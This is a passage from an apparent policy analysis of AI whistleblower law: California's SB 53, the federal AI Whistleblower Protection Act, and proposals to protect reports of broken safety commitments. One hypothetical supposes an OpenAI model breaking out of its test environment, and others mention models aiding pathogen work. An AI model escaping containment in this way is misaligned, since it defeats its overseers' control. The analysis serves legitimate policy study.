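Some much larger harms also fall outside SB 53's definition. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a model might threaten hundreds of lives in separate incidents without any single incident reaching the threshold. The definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so it leaves out any attack that a person directs, however large. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada as an example of how deadly such activity can be.

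*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the real reason was, harm to children from a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's definition, so an employee with similar concerns would do better to look for a false assurance to parents.

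In the sixth row, the developer has broken the law and the evaluator's contractor may have the best evidence of it, but California's statutes don't protect contractors. The contractor could still send the SEC a tip about misled investors, but the developer could then end the contractor's access to its models.

### Why a candid developer is hard to report

These laws mostly punish dishonesty, so if a developer promises little and admits its risks, its staff may have nothing to report, even if the risks are grave. Wilson and colleagues raised this problem in June 2025 while discussing the theory that a broken safety commitment can amount to securities fraud. They pointed out that the theory wouldn't help employees of a company that built very dangerous models but had made no commitments. California's SB 53, enacted later, has narrowed the gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework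 and follow it, but each developer still writes its own.

One could reply that whistleblowing exposes what a company hides, so it isn't needed when a developer has published an alarming test result. Customers can then leave, journalists can write about the result and lawmakers can call hearings, without any employee risking their job.

That reply is good when the developer has told the public everything, but most disclosures are much more general. Anthropic, for example, warned investors about existential risks without saying which model could cause a catastrophe or how. Suppose a developer has published a similar warning, and an employee then learns that its next model gives beginners real help with a dangerous pathogen. The developer has made no claim about that model and broken no promise, so it has probably deceived nobody, but the public still doesn't know about the danger. If the employee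 isn't one of the covered safety staff, none of the three hooks is likely to protect a report.

### Why a falsehood is easier to prove than a danger

The focus on honesty also means that a judge doesn't have to decide whose risk estimate is right. Suppose an employee believes that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year, while the company's experts honestly put the chance at one in a million. A year without a disaster wouldn't prove the employee wrong, because that outcome is likely under either estimate, and a judge has no good way to choose between them.

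A judge can decide whether a developer ran a test it claimed to have run by checking for a result on file, without knowing the probability of a disaster.

This also gives employers some protection, because a contradiction between two documents is much harder to invent than a general complaint that AI is dangerous. Almost anyone at an AI company could sincerely make that complaint, so a law that protected every such complaint would make it hard to manage a safety team.

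But the advantage is smaller when the promise is badly written, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an employee can't settle what an ambiguous table means by checking a file.

### Protecting reports of danger directly

Congress could let employees report a danger without finding a violation first. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered S.1792, would protect reports about two things. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. The other is an "AI violation", which can be either:

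- a violation of federal law during, or related to, the development, deployment or use of AI; or
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Luskin writes that whistleblowers need only act in good faith, but the text sets a higher standard, reasonable belief. They could report to a federal regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a manager, among others. If their employer retaliated, they could get their jobs back with double back pay, and the employer could not use a contract to force them into arbitration first.

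Unlike SB 53, the bill doesn't require a risk to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts haven't interpreted it to require a catastrophe. In their hypothetical example, the bill could have protected an employee who warned the government before July 2026 that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment. Under California law at the time, the employee would probably have needed to point to a violation, such as a false public assurance about how tightly OpenAI controlled its models.

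The bill would also strengthen protection for reporting violations of the FTC Act and securities law. Both are federal, so an employee could report a violation of either to a manager or a federal agency. This would particularly help OpenAI's staff, who generally lack federal protection for internal complaints while the company is private.

The federal bill would give less protection to employees who report violations of SB 53, because it doesn't cover violations of state law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that a federal statute could therefore protect less than some state laws already do. This wouldn't matter much for most employees in California, since section 1102.5 would still cover them. But a contractor in California who reported that a developer had skipped a promised test without disclosing it might not be protected under either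 law. These critics would amend the bill to include state laws on AI.

They also want to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that the employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that an employer could call any token measure an appropriate response. The first point is a little overstated, since the employee needs only a reasonable belief about each. But the wording could exclude the earliest reports. If an employee discovers a danger in the morning and tells their manager that afternoon, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so a court might decide that there was no failure to respond for the employee to report.

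The bill also leaves a gap for outside evaluators, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators often test models under unpaid partnerships with the developer, so their staff would have no claim against the developer. The evaluator's contractor in the table would be protected against the evaluator, which pays them, but not against the developer whose conduct they reported.

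Double back pay could also be worth less than it appears. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only cash as back pay, doubling a year's cash would only roughly replace that year's full pay. They propose that the bill explicitly count equity as part of back pay. They also propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $100 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

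A dismissed employee has to complain to the Labor Department before suing, under the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that gives people 90 days. The bill doesn't extend that period, so someone who waited a year would probably be too late. This is easy to miss because the bill also allows up to six years to sue, or three from when the employee should have known the key facts, and Gitau and colleagues list only those limits. An employee who complained in time could go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. That option is valuable because investigations can be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that one under the aviation law, into the case of the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, took nearly four years.

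Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill won't protect disclosures to the press or warnings about highly speculative future harms. They consider these limits sensible because a broader law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor. Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

### Where the bill stands

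Six senators, three from each party, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. It went to the Senate's labour committee, and its House companion, H.R.3460, went to the Education and Workforce Committee, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). The Senate bill was still in committee in the summer of 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

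Its sponsors have tried a faster route through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to that bill. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment improves on the original whistleblower bill by covering contractors, but the original already covers them. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions.

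None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Bills that haven't passed expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Protecting reports of broken commitments

Another proposal, by Wilson and colleagues, would protect reports of broken safety promises whether or not breaking them is illegal. Employees could tell their company or the government about conduct they reasonably believe violates the law, poses a significant risk to public welfare or violates the company's "public commitments". A commitment could be on the company's website or come from an AI summit, so the Seoul promises would count.

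This would be simpler than any of the three hooks for reporting the skipped test. The employee would need only the promise and evidence that the company had broken it. They wouldn't have to show that anyone had relied on a false statement, or that the developer was large enough to be covered by SB 53. It also wouldn't matter whether the promise was in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or in its separate document for the law. The proposal also covers contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns, so the evaluator's contractor might gain some protection.

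Vague promises would be a problem because nearly any disagreement at work could be reported as a breach of a commitment to "building AI responsibly". Courts already distinguish factual claims from puffery, meaning promotional language too vague to rely on. A statute could apply a similar test by protecting only reports about specific, checkable promises, though Wilson and colleagues don't propose such a limit.

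The other difficulty is that if breaking the promise is legal, the official who receives the report may have no power to act. The information could still help lawmakers or prompt a closer look at the company's other statements, but the employee would have taken a personal risk for an uncertain result.

Companies might also respond by promising less. SB 53 creates the same incentive, and probably a stronger one, because it lets the state fine a developer for the breach itself. Under this proposal, a company that broke a promise would face no penalty unless it retaliated against the employee who reported it.

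Wilson and colleagues endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act even though it has no provision on public commitments. Two of them, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, also helped write both 2026 critiques, so the three publications aren't independent evidence that these are the right reforms. Still, protecting reports of danger and protecting reports of broken commitments work well together. The first helps when a developer has test results and ignores them, and the second helps when it has skipped the test and nobody knows how dangerous the model is. If Congress enacted only one, protecting reports of danger would be the better choice, because a developer couldn't escape it by rewriting its promises.

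Neither would help much if the developer had never promised the test or run it. The employee would have no broken commitment to report and probably no evidence of a specific danger. The law would have to require more than honesty to cover that case. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that Senate negotiators were debating in September whether to make AI companies show that they take reasonable precautions against harm. Hashim and colleagues describe three newer proposals that would set up a federal system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

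If one of the three bills made the biological-weapons test compulsory, skipping it would violate federal law, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover a report of that violation even if the developer had never promised to run the test. But the strictest of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, requires approval before a company releases a model, and in the example only the developer's own staff are using the model.
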